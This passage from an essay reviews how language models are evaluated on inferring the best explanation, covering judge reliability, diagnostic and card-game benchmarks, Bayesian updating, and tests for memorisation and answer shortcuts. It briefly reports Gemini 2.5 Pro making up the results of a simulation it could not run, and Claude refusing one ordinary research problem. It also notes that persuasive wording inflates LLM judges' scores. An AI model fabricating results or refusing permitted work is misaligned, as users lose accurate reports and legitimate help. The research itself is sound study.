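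That puzzle also shows why a model can recover few of the rules and still explain well. Two yes-or-no inputs allow only 16 possible patterns of output, and eight of them fit the puzzle's single observation. Chen and colleagues get to 40 by counting some logically equivalent rules separately, such as "x" and "x and (x or y)", which no observation of the inputs and outputs could distinguish. The models overwhelmingly proposed short rules, and in the hardest setting none recovered any rule with four or five logical operators. Chen and colleagues call this a simplicity bias. It would be a weakness in a geneticist's assistant if the longer rules stood for different biological mechanisms, but someone who only wants the best explanation has good reason to leave out "x and (x or y)".

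### Scoring the virtues directly

Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, tried to measure what GEAR leaves out. Their system, IBE-Eval, takes a question with two possible answers and has a model write an explanation for each, as a chain of if–then steps. It then computes several scores from the text:

- For consistency, GPT-3.5 translates the explanation into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a solver tries to prove the conclusion from the premise.
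- For parsimony, IBE-Eval counts the rules that the solver needed (proof depth) and the nouns in the explanation that appear in neither the question nor the answer (concept drift).
- For coherence, a smaller language model scores how strongly each "if" clause supports its "then" clause, and IBE-Eval takes the average.
- For uncertainty, another model scores hedging phrases such as "might be".

A linear regression, fitted to examples with known answers, combines the scores, and IBE-Eval picks the explanation with the higher total.

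*PEIRCE* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that uses three of these scores. A cat chased a bird, and the model has to say what happened next. GPT-4o explained one answer by saying that the bird saw a threat and escaped. For the other, it suggested that the startled bird stopped foraging and then happened to find a worm.

| | The bird flew away | The bird caught a worm |
|---|---|---|
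| New concepts (fewer is better) | 6 | 9 |
| Coherence (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty (lower is better) | 1.03 | 2.33 |

Dalal and colleagues tested IBE-Eval on explanations that GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 gave for everyday cause-and-effect questions from e-CARE and the older benchmark COPA. IBE-Eval picked the explanation for the correct answer 70 to 77 per cent of the time, where guessing would get 50. GPT-3.5, used as an LLM judge, picked it 43 to 63 per cent of the time. IBE-Eval's judgments also correlated better with human judgments than GPT-3.5's did (0.64 against 0.31), although the researchers made the human judgments themselves.

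Scoring explanations by consistency identified the right one only 51 to 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The models could construct a logically valid argument for either answer, so a valid argument for an explanation is very weak evidence that the explanation is right. Arguments for the wrong answer did use about 6 per cent more steps and 10 per cent more new concepts.

Hedging was the strongest predictor overall, which counts against reading IBE-Eval as a measure of explanatory quality, because a confident tone doesn't make an explanation better. More likely, the models hedged because they already had low confidence in the answer they had to defend, and IBE-Eval detected that low confidence.

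The parsimony scores are crude as well. To explain how students were killing patients, Semmelweis had to bring in autopsies and unwashed hands, and the concept drift score would penalise both. Describing a mechanism is a virtue in an explanation, but it usually takes extra steps and nouns, which the formula penalises. IBE-Eval also doesn't check whether the steps are true, as Dalal and colleagues acknowledge, and it still depends on gold answers because its weights come from questions with known answers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging accounts of how neural networks work, separates virtues, which are signs of truth, from values, which scientists merely prize in practice. IBE-Eval's weights are some evidence that short, coherent explanations tend to be right for everyday questions, but they may not carry over to medicine or software.

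The follow-up by Quan and colleagues used newer GPT-4o explanations but only 20 questions, too few to support firm conclusions. IBE-Eval's 70 to 74 per cent on e-CARE is also below the average for the models that simply chose an answer in Salimi and colleagues' AbductionBench. The main reason to use explicit scores now is that anyone can see how they are calculated.

### Can another model do the marking?

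Many benchmarks use an LLM judge because it can score any explanation in any subject. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists known problems, including sensitivity to the order of the responses and a preference for the judge's own writing or for familiar text. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports that judges also tend to apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions. Running the judge twice won't reveal these problems, because it can make the same mistake both times.

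Model judges agree well with experts when the experts have already broken the question into parts. In *PRBench* (2025), judges decided whether answers to professional problems met specific criteria. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.605 between GPT-4.1 and the experts and 0.589 between the experts themselves. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the scores a jury of models gave to diagnoses had a correlation of 0.68 with an expert panel's scores, compared with 0.40 for a second human panel, though the second panel rescored only 30 cases.

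Agreement is worse on some of the questions that matter most for IBE. In *HypoKG* (2026), two judges of biomedical hypotheses agreed least about whether the claims were in proportion to the evidence. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had judges assess explanations of how parts of a language model work. The kappa between these judges and people was only 0.48 on whether a plan for testing the explanation was sound, and the researchers dropped that criterion from their official scores. People also agreed less with each other on it, so the difficulty isn't limited to models.

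A language model judge can be unreliable even when it only has to match an answer to a known diagnosis. In *ROUNDS* (2026), two doctors reviewed 70 diagnoses without knowing what the judge, GPT-5-mini, had decided. The judge rarely missed a valid match, but the doctors confirmed only 68.7 per cent of the matches it accepted. If the same share were valid across a whole benchmark, a reported accuracy of 60 per cent would mean a true accuracy of about 41 per cent.

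### When a good story sways the judge

The worry about fluent stories now has direct experimental support. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They then repeated the test with explanations added to the same answers. On average, the judges rejected 42.4 per cent of wrong answers without an explanation, 29.7 per cent with a plain justification and 28.6 per cent with a chain of thought. Deliberately persuasive arguments were no better at misleading the judges than plain ones.

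The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so the explanations might simply have made them readier to say yes. Signal detection theory can separate this from a change in how well they tell right from wrong. Let w be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and r the share of right answers that it rejects, and let z convert a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

discriminability = z(w) − z(r)

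criterion = ½ × [z(w) + z(r)]

A lower criterion means that the judge accepts answers more readily. Explanations lowered the criterion by about 0.4 on average and made no clear difference to discriminability. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change in criterion.

The content of the explanation mattered. Vague text that looked like an explanation made judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from other questions made them much stricter. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna resisted the effect in the main test, though Luna showed it on a second set of images. Telling judges to be conservative, or to solve the problem first, helped on average but not for every model.

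These judges were checking answers against pictures, which they already did poorly. But *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive language raised the scores that all 14 judges it tested gave to incorrect mathematical solutions, so the weakness isn't limited to images. A model that writes fuller justifications could therefore outscore a terser one that gives the same answers. In Lipton's terms, such a judge mistakes a lovely explanation for a likely one. Researchers could measure this effect by mixing in equally polished explanations that they know to be false and reporting how many the judge accepts.

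### Matching the score to the claim

The right score depends on what someone wants to say about the model:

| Claim | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| It found the true cause. | A gold answer, if independent evidence has established the cause |
| Its explanation fits the evidence. | A program that checks every observation |
| It thinks of different explanations. | GEAR's γ and β, for consistent hypotheses only |
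| It overlooks few possibilities. | HypoSpace's recovery, with equivalent hypotheses merged |
| Its explanation has a particular merit, such as giving a mechanism. | Specific criteria written by experts, with an LLM judge checked against those experts |
| It prefers the best explanation to the rivals. | The model's ranking or probabilities, compared with what the evidence supports |

IBE is about the last claim, which neither GEAR nor HypoSpace tests. Testers can test it with a problem that states the priors and likelihoods, like the earlier one about the wet pavement and dry roofs. A model that gave street cleaning the probability calculated by Bayes' rule would deserve full marks, even if it had actually rained.

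This kind of scoring favours the Bayesian side of the dispute with Douven, who would give the better explanation a bonus. It also requires probabilities that nobody has for most real events. Without them, a tester can still ask a model for its preferred explanation and then offer it a better rival and a weaker one, as with the car that wouldn't start, provided experts agree on which is which.

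## Do models seek the right evidence and change their minds?

In a one-shot test, the question writer has already chosen which facts matter, and a model can match the whole description to a familiar conclusion without comparing explanations. If the evidence arrives over several turns, a tester can see whether the model's conclusion changes with it. If the model has to ask for the evidence, the tester can also see whether it looks where rival explanations make different predictions. For example, rain and street cleaning would both wet the pavement, but only rain would wet the roofs, so someone deciding between the two should check the roofs.

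These tests also show when a model stops looking for evidence. Davey and Dellsén both hold that people should accept the best explanation only fairly late in an inquiry, and a one-shot question can't show whether a model would wait that long.

### Sticking with the first suspect

AbductionBench includes one test of passive evidence, which arrives in a fixed order that the model can't influence. Salimi and colleagues built it from 57 cases in AthenaBench, a cybersecurity benchmark in which a model has to name the group behind a series of attacks. Each case has 15 to 25 pieces of evidence about the group's motives, techniques and past attacks. The model received the evidence over four to six turns and named a suspect after each turn.

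Eight models attempted 50 cases each, for a total of 400 episodes. In 78.5 per cent of episodes, the model named the same group at every turn. Models went from a wrong first answer to a right last one in only seven episodes, and from right to wrong in two. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy rose from 40 to 44 per cent for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 24 to 30 per cent for GPT-5.6-Luna, while the other six models finished with the same accuracy they started with. Qwen-3.5-2B changed its answer in 48 per cent of its episodes but never ended with the right group.

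Most of the answers the models stuck to were incorrect. The scores imply that the first answer was wrong in 326 episodes and that the models later corrected about 2 per cent of these mistakes.

Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the explanation they form from the first evidence. But a lack of knowledge could produce the same pattern, because a model that has never learned which group uses a certain technique gains nothing from reading about that technique on the fourth turn. Giving the same models each case all at once would help distinguish these explanations, because anchoring can't be the main problem if they do no better that way. The models could also see their own earlier answers, which may have encouraged them to repeat themselves. Salimi and colleagues had also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum for Gemini-3.8-Flash, which doesn't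 allow it to be off. The result therefore describes models that answer with little or no reasoning beforehand.

### Asking the patient

In AbductionBench's interactive medical tests, the model has to question a simulated patient or examiner before it gives a diagnosis. The best scores were 58 per cent on VivaBench, 44 on Med-Inquire and 40 on MedQDx. On an interactive version of DDXPlus, the small Gemma-4-E2B came first with 44 per cent, while Gemini-3.8-Flash got 22. In that test, a text search picks the patient's replies from a questionnaire, so the scores may depend partly on which models' wording the search matches.

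An LLM judge decided whether each question or action was relevant to the gold answer. Over an episode, the share judged relevant fell from 52 to 25 per cent for Gemini-3.8-Flash, from 46 to 24 for Gemma-4-31B and from 37 to 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna. These figures also include a test on faults in cloud computing. Episodes that began with a relevant question were more likely to end in a correct answer.

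The fall in relevance from early to late questions is probably less serious than it looks. Only long episodes have late questions, and long episodes tend to be harder, so the early and late figures cover different mixes of cases. Fewer good questions also remain later in an episode. Relevance to the gold answer is a poor measure of a question's quality, since a doctor who rules out a heart attack has learned something important even if the patient turns out to have a pulled muscle. As in the passive test, the models had little or no built-in reasoning.

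A stronger reasoning model had already done much better on a similar task. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a benchmark called SDBench. The player, a model or a doctor, starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Another model holds the full case file and reveals only what the player asks for. If the player orders a test that isn't in the file, this model makes up a plausible result, because a missing result could reveal that the player is on the wrong track.

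OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6 per cent of the cases correctly, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20 per cent on the 56 most recent ones. The doctors were generalists who couldn't look anything up or consult a specialist, so the gap doesn't mean that o3 is four times as good as a doctor. Still, o3's score shows that a model can start with little information, gather its own evidence and usually reach the right explanation. Memory of the published cases is unlikely to be the main reason for the high score, because the models did at least as well on the recent cases, most of which appeared after their training data ended.

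o3 was less good at choosing tests. It spent an average of $7,850 per case, against the doctors' $2,963. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering anything, and solved the case for $795.

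MAI-DxO prompts an ordinary language model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, one picks the tests that best distinguish them, and one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch the costs and check for mistakes. With o3 as the underlying model, accuracy rose to 81.9 per cent and the cost fell to $4,735, but only the fall in cost was statistically significant. This suggests that o3 was already good at explaining the evidence it had, and that the panel mostly improved its choice of what evidence to seek.

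Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues' *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on 20 blood cancer cases, each in three rounds, from the first appointment to long-term treatment. The models requested an average of 7.5 items of information in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. In the third round they obtained only about a quarter of the available information, often leaving genetic results unread. Models that obtained more of it across the cases also scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69.

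When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, it reached a fully correct one by the third round 34.4 per cent of the time. The strongest models did far better. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven out of eight, whereas Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one out of 14. These numbers are small, but they are evidence against the idea that all language models anchor on their first diagnosis.

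Braitsch and colleagues also report that about half of the correct first diagnoses had deteriorated by the third round. This is mostly because the third round required the exact genetic subtype of a cancer. A model that kept the right disease but left out the subtype was marked down from correct to partly correct, even though it hadn't replaced a good explanation with a bad one.

### When is there enough evidence?

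In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models commit to a diagnosis at the right time. They divided 1,050 published medical cases into single findings, about 26 per case, and revealed them one at a time. After each finding, the model had to choose one of ten diagnoses or wait. Three other models had marked the point at which the evidence first ruled out all nine wrong diagnoses, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed.

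That is a strict standard, since a doctor may reasonably act before ruling out every alternative. But the test does not penalize waiting, so models have little reason to answer early, and many still did. Qwen3.8-27B answered too early in 36.6 per cent of cases. When the researchers blocked answers until the models had sufficient evidence, accuracy on the affected cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model.

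Shuffling the findings that came before the sufficient point also changed the outcome in 29 to 53 per cent of cases. When the model reached that point under both orders, each of the ten diagnoses usually had a similar probability under either one. The order therefore seems to have affected whether the model committed to a diagnosis more than it affected the probabilities.

*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) found a similar pattern. When models got the diagnostic question only after all the evidence, their accuracy was about four percentage points lower than when they saw the same cases in one go. Accuracy fell much further when they knew the question from the start and could answer at any time. So the models could combine evidence from several turns, and most of the drop came from answering before they had it all. In psychiatry, *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) also found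 that accuracy fell when information came in stages, though less for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 than for weaker models.

Sometimes waiting wouldn't help because the right answer isn't among the options, a problem van Fraassen calls the "bad lot". In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) deleted the correct option from 500 medical exam questions. The five models they tested still picked one of the remaining options 55 to 81 per cent of the time. Exam questions normally include the right answer, though, so a model could reasonably treat these as if they did too. Instructions that emphasised safety reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them.

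### A card game with a secret rule

Eleusis is a card game from the 1950s in which one player invents a secret rule about which cards are allowed, and the others try to discover it by playing cards. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, turned the game into a benchmark in February 2026. Playing a card is a small experiment, and the rule a player proposes has to explain why some cards were accepted and others rejected. Some of the 26 rules are simple, such as "only red cards". Others depend on earlier cards, such as "the rank must go up or stay the same after a red card and go down or stay the same after a black one". Fifteen models played each rule three times, with different hands.

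On every turn, the model plays a card, writes down its current rule and states its confidence. It can also make an official guess. Another model translates the proposed rule into code, and a program plays out 100 random continuations of the game to check whether it ever disagrees with the secret rule. This avoids a problem with gold answers, where equivalent rules are often marked wrong because they differ from the expected one. For example, if the secret rule is that each card must have the same colour as the one before and the first card is red, only red cards will ever be allowed, so "only red cards" counts as correct.

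Every model except GPT-5.2 Pro was badly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence didn't match how often it was right. When these models reported 80 per cent confidence, their rule was often correct only about 20 per cent of the time. The marking exaggerates this a little, because a rule that is wrong about a single card counts as wrong, but the models had to find the exact rule and their confidence should have reflected that. GPT-5.2 Pro's confidence was close to its success rate.

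How much overconfidence costs depends on when a model guesses. Each extra turn costs one point and each wrong guess costs two. Let p be the probability that the current rule is correct. Guessing now instead of on the next turn gains a point with probability p and loses two with probability 1 − p, so the expected gain is

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

This is positive if p is greater than two thirds, so a well-calibrated player should guess once its confidence passes 67 per cent. The true threshold is probably somewhat lower, because a wrong guess also eliminates a rule. A model that guesses at 80 per cent confidence when its real chance of being right is 20 per cent loses an average of 1.4 points per guess. Most models rarely guessed below a stated confidence of 80 per cent, which partly offset their overconfidence.

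Some models waited too long to guess. GPT-5.2 Pro eventually solved 97 per cent of its rounds and made only 0.13 wrong guesses per round, but it waited an average of 4.6 turns after finding the right rule and came fifth, with about 15 points per round. Gemini 3 Pro guessed sooner and won with 17.3. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 guessed too readily and lost many points on wrong guesses. Anyone who wants the right explanation and can wait for it would prefer GPT-5.2 Pro despite its lower score.

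Haiku 4.5 also produced some needlessly complicated rules. In one game, the secret rule was that ranks come in pairs, and the accepted cards happened to alternate between spades and diamonds. Haiku's proposed rule included the pairs but also required the suits to alternate and set conditions on how often each rank could appear. The last accepted card was the nine of spades, so playing the nine of hearts would have shown whether the suits mattered. Hugging Face did not analyse whether models chose cards that could prove them wrong, which is the part of the game most relevant to seeking evidence. It also did not have people play the same games for comparison.

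### Do models update as Bayes' rule requires?

Bayes' rule says exactly how far a conclusion should move. If two hypotheses compete, new evidence should change their odds by this amount:

log(new odds) − log(old odds) = log(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) calculated all three quantities from the probabilities that models assigned to text. For example, it measured the odds a model gave that a speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare, before and after the speaker mentioned liking social observers.

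The models were fairly small, with up to about 15 billion parameters, and were trained only to predict text. The changes in their odds correlated with the correct changes, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5, and larger models generally did better. But all of them changed their odds too little. In the Qwen model, the log odds changed on average by only 48% of the correct amount. In the earlier example, the odds favored rain over street cleaning by 4.2 to 1 until the dry roofs shifted them to 4.5 to 1 in favor of cleaning. A reasoner whose log odds changed by only 48% of that amount would end up thinking the two about equally likely.

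Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested newer models on a problem that states all the probabilities. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and told the model how common each class was and what results each would tend to produce. The model chose experiments, saw the results and gave a probability for each class. They compared its probabilities q with the correct ones p by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all hypotheses of

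p × log(p ÷ q)

This measure is zero for a perfect match and is especially large when a model gives very low probability to a hypothesis that is still plausible. Suppose the correct probabilities are 82 per cent for cleaning and 18 per cent for rain. An answer of 50–50 scores 0.22, while an answer of 99 per cent for cleaning scores a worse 0.37, even though it favours the more likely hypothesis.

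With reasoning switched off, all five open models gave the true class over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian reasoner that chose its own experiments. The newer ones often identified the most likely protein but were far too confident in it or not confident enough. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it calculated almost exactly the right probabilities, and Gemma-4-31B did as well as the ideal reasoner throughout.

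In a harder version of the task, the probabilities have no exact formula, so the model has to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but couldn't run a simulation, so it made up the results of one. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a proper simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

Training can also improve how models update their beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that a model trained on the outputs of an ideal Bayesian reasoner in a flight recommendation task behaved in a nearly Bayesian way. Training on the correct answers worked less well, which makes sense because a correct answer doesn't show how much confidence the evidence justified.

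### Choosing experiments better than experts

The best evidence that models can seek evidence well comes from tests on AI research problems. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The tested model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

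Efficiency was measured as the computing time the best human needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. If the human used 40 hours and the model used 20, the model's efficiency was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Claude refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone made almost no difference.

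This result is striking, but the problems reward better scores rather than better explanations. A researcher can improve a system by trying sensible changes and keeping the ones that work, without knowing why they do. Jaffe and Sherburn think most of the progress on their benchmark has come from this kind of optimisation.

The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the best human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical experiments, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Luck is always a rival explanation for a small improvement, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment and usually didn't test for it.

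### Model strength, reasoning or the kind of task?

Opus 5.5 is much stronger than any model in AbductionBench, and strength clearly matters. The best models recovered from most of their early errors in blood cancer cases, and efficiency in TasteVal has risen about 85-fold since GPT-4. But strength can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-4-31B updated almost perfectly on evidence about invented proteins, while its accuracy didn't improve at all as evidence accumulated in the AthenaBench cases. The obvious differences are that in the protein test, Filbry and colleagues had switched the model's reasoning on and told it how strongly each hypothesis predicted each result.

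Most of the model's success in the protein worlds came from reasoning, since it did badly on the same problems without it. More reasoning also seemed to help in TasteVal, where Claude Opus 5.0 did better at higher reasoning settings. It did better still when Jaffe and Sherburn made it keep thinking between experiments, though this further gain was within the margin of error. In that setup, it often wrote down what result it expected and what would make it abandon an idea.

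Feng and colleagues found the opposite. Switching reasoning on raised Qwen3.8-27B's rate of early answers from 37 to 94 per cent and cut its accuracy from 73 to 37 per cent. All seven models they tested this way answered earlier with reasoning on. However, their medical cases required the model to decide after every finding whether to stop, whereas the protein worlds only required it to report its probabilities. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems that contain everything needed to solve them, so more reasoning could plausibly make a model readier to answer. On this reading, reasoning helps a model work out what the evidence supports but can make it worse at noticing that the evidence is incomplete.

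The kind of task also matters. In TasteVal, every experiment returns a score, so a model soon finds out when an idea is bad, whereas a diagnostician gets no such signal. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether this feedback matters by hiding the scores on four problems. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the human experts in the comparison could see their scores. Still, efficiency fell by more than half in both the strong model and the weak one, which suggests that quick feedback accounts for part of the good result.

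Stronger models also don't reliably stop at the right time. In the study by Feng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 answered too early in only 11 per cent of cases, but in 60 per cent it never answered, much as GPT-5.2 Pro kept playing cards after it had found the rule. Its accuracy, counting unanswered cases as errors, was 34 per cent. Accuracy rose to 85 per cent when the researchers built a system around the model that looked up similar diseases in a reference work and had a second copy of the model review each proposed diagnosis.

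Most of that improvement seems to have come from the simpler parts of the system. On a sample of 200 cases, Opus 4.8 still scored 75 per cent without the reference work or the reviewer. The remaining parts mainly kept the evidence in order and showed the model no more than its last two actions, so that a long run of decisions to wait wouldn't lead it to wait again. If limiting the visible actions caused the improvement, Opus 4.8 had been copying its earlier behaviour more than weighing the evidence. The models that kept naming the same hackers could also see all their previous answers, and hiding those answers would be an easy way to test whether they had the same problem.

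## How much of a good score is memory or shortcut?

A model could name Justin Tanner as the department store murderer without working out where anybody was. It might have memorized the published solution. It might rely on a cue in the wording, such as an odd amount of detail about one suspect. Or it might follow a fixed pattern, such as always accusing the last suspect listed, that happens to give the right answer this time. The score would be the same in every case, so testers need separate checks for memory, wording cues and fixed patterns.

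### Memory

It is hard to write a good mystery or invent a realistic patient, so benchmark designers often borrow published material. The puzzles in *True Detective* come, with their writers' solutions, from a website that had been running for about 14 years. Doctors publish difficult cases in journals together with the diagnosis, and other websites may reproduce them. ART takes its stories from a public collection, so a model may already have read what happened between the two observations. (This helps less than one might think, because ART's hypotheses don't come from the stories.)

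Training can inflate a score even without contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model trained on 10,000 problems of one type may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern, even if it has never seen that problem. Most published contamination tests look only for the items themselves.

*True Detective* reports no contamination test, although the *Watson & Holmes* benchmark (2026) raises the possibility that models saw some of the puzzles in training. Salimi and colleagues don't report one either in the main text of AbductionBench, where Gemini-3.8-Flash solved 73.3 per cent of a sample of the puzzles. Older results give some indirect evidence. GPT-4 named the right suspect 83 per cent of the time when the prompt included the writer's solution. Perfect recall of the solutions would presumably have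 a similar effect, so memory could explain a score of 73.3 per cent. But GPT-4 solved only 38 per cent without the solutions, even though many of the puzzles had been online for years, and it tended to succeed on the ones that people found easy. That looks more like reasoning than recall, though newer models may have memorised more.

Gupta (2025), in *WHODUNIT*, tested for memory by changing the characters' names in out-of-copyright mysteries. One version swapped all the names, and others used names from Harry Potter or the names of film stars. GPT-4o identified the culprit about 83 per cent of the time overall, and *Watson & Holmes* puts the drop from changing the names at only about 1 to 3 per cent. Gupta's account of the drop is inconsistent. The abstract attributes it mainly to famous names, but the results section reports that accuracy fell when all the names were swapped and was higher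 with the famous ones. A small drop is weak evidence against memory, since anyone who knows a Sherlock Holmes story would recognise it under other names. Gupta also doesn't mention removing the scene in which the detective names the culprit, so the models may have been given the answer in the text.

Some tests on medical cases are more direct. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) searched its model's training text for 512-character passages from 302 case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It found matches for 51 reports (16.9 per cent), all published before 2022. The model did about as well on newer reports as on older ones. A search for exact passages misses summaries and paraphrases, but this is still a better test than most, because outsiders usually can't see a model's training data.

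Outsiders can instead compare cases from before and after a model's cutoff, the date when its training data ends. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview included the right diagnosis in 79.8 per cent of older cases and 73.5 per cent of newer ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But judging from the overall score, only about 34 of the 143 cases were newer, too few to rule out a true drop of 20 points.

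In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on cases published after their cutoffs than on the full set, though the largest drop was only about 4 per cent. The full set includes the newer cases, so this comparison understates the difference between old and new cases. But medical knowledge also goes out of date, which would lower scores on new cases even if no model had memorised anything.

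Some benchmarks can't use this method. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* took its 67 cases from textbooks published between 2020 and 2023, before every tested model's cutoff. The researchers argue that memory would have helped most with interpreting hearing tests, but the models did worst there. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much memory raised the other scores.

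Another way to check for memorisation is to give a model the first part of a document and ask it to continue. *EarlyDx* (2026) reports this test on radiology reports from a widely copied hospital database. The open-weight model never reproduced ten tokens in a row from the real continuation. For the commercial models, the evidence was too limited to establish memorisation or rule out earlier exposure. No test of this kind can fully rule out exposure, because a document can influence a model's answers even if the model can't recite it.

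Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. An LLM judge decided whether the result matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8 per cent of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9 per cent, and the weakest model 9.3 per cent. Across twelve models, accuracy was 7.4 points higher on the questions a model could reconstruct than on those it couldn't.

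If a model can reconstruct about a quarter of the questions and is 7.4 points more accurate on those, a rough estimate is that memory adds only about two points to its overall score. The contribution could be larger, since a model may have memorised questions that it can't reconstruct. It could also be smaller, because a model can sometimes work out a question from four distinctive answer options, and easy questions may be easier both to reconstruct and to answer. The figure for diagnosis alone may differ, since the exams also test medical facts and treatment. Still, the estimate fits the small drops in *LiveMedBench*, and memory probably accounts for only a few points of most diagnostic scores. There is no comparable estimate for detective puzzles.

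### Clues in the wording

A researcher can test whether the wording of the hypotheses reveals the answer by showing a model the hypotheses without the observations. The model's score is called an answer-only baseline. A score well above chance must come from something other than inference to the best explanation, because the model hasn't seen the evidence to be explained.

Bhagavatula and colleagues trained a version of BERT on ART's hypotheses alone:

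| What BERT saw | Accuracy on ART (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 50.4 |
| The two hypotheses | 59.5 |
| The hypotheses and the earlier observation | 63.5 |
| The hypotheses and the later observation | 66.6 |
| The hypotheses and both observations (best version) | 68.9 |

So BERT could get about half of its advantage over guessing without seeing any evidence. Some of this may be legitimate, because one hypothesis can be more probable than another before any evidence, and Bayes' rule takes that into account. But the small edits that produced the wrong hypotheses may also have left traces, such as an extra "not".

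The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers filtered the items. When they used an early GPT model instead of BERT to select the hardest pairs, BERT scored 55.9 per cent from the hypotheses alone and 72 per cent from the full input, so only about a quarter of its advantage over chance (50 per cent) came from the hypotheses alone.

Stronger models may be better at finding such clues. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), language models shown only the options of multiple-choice questions did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer in 11 of 12 comparisons, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. A baseline from BERT may therefore understate what current models can learn from ART's wording, and the main text of AbductionBench doesn't give a newer one. Gemini-3.8-Flash's 94 per cent on ART is so far above BERT's 59.5 that the model probably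 does use the observations, but a new answer-only test would be easy to run and would confirm whether it does.

Removing the options also removes any clues in them. When Nananukul and Kejriwal did this, mean accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent. Clues probably account for only part of the drop, because a list also allows lucky guesses. As with DDXPlus, it also helps models recognise answers they wouldn't have proposed.

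Neither test detects clues in the evidence itself. Doctors write case reports after they know the diagnosis, and *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* warns that the reports' wording may foreshadow it. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient had botulism will probably mention the home-canned vegetables and leave out the rest of the week's meals. A model reading this report has a much easier job than the doctor who first saw the patient. Notes written before anyone knew the diagnosis would make a fairer test.

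### Fixed habits

Habits are harder to spot because each answer can look reasonable by itself. Suppose a puzzle includes the facts that Fae is a tiger, tigers are felines and felines are mammals. The best explanation may be about felines, one step up from tigers, or mammals, two steps up. A model that always answers "mammals" will get every two-step puzzle right.

In 2026 a student of Saparov's looked for this habit with puzzles adapted from InAbHyD, which use invented concepts instead of animals. For most of the models, accuracy on one-step puzzles and accuracy on two-step puzzles added up to roughly 100 per cent. A model that ignores what the puzzle calls for would produce this result. If it chooses the higher concept with probability q every time, then

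accuracy on two-step puzzles = q

accuracy on one-step puzzles = 1 − q

and the two always add up to 1. A model that could reliably tell which level was right would score close to 100 per cent on both. For DeepSeek V3, the student also found a 73 per cent overlap between successes on two-step puzzles and failures on one-step puzzles, which suggests that it often gave the higher concept in both.

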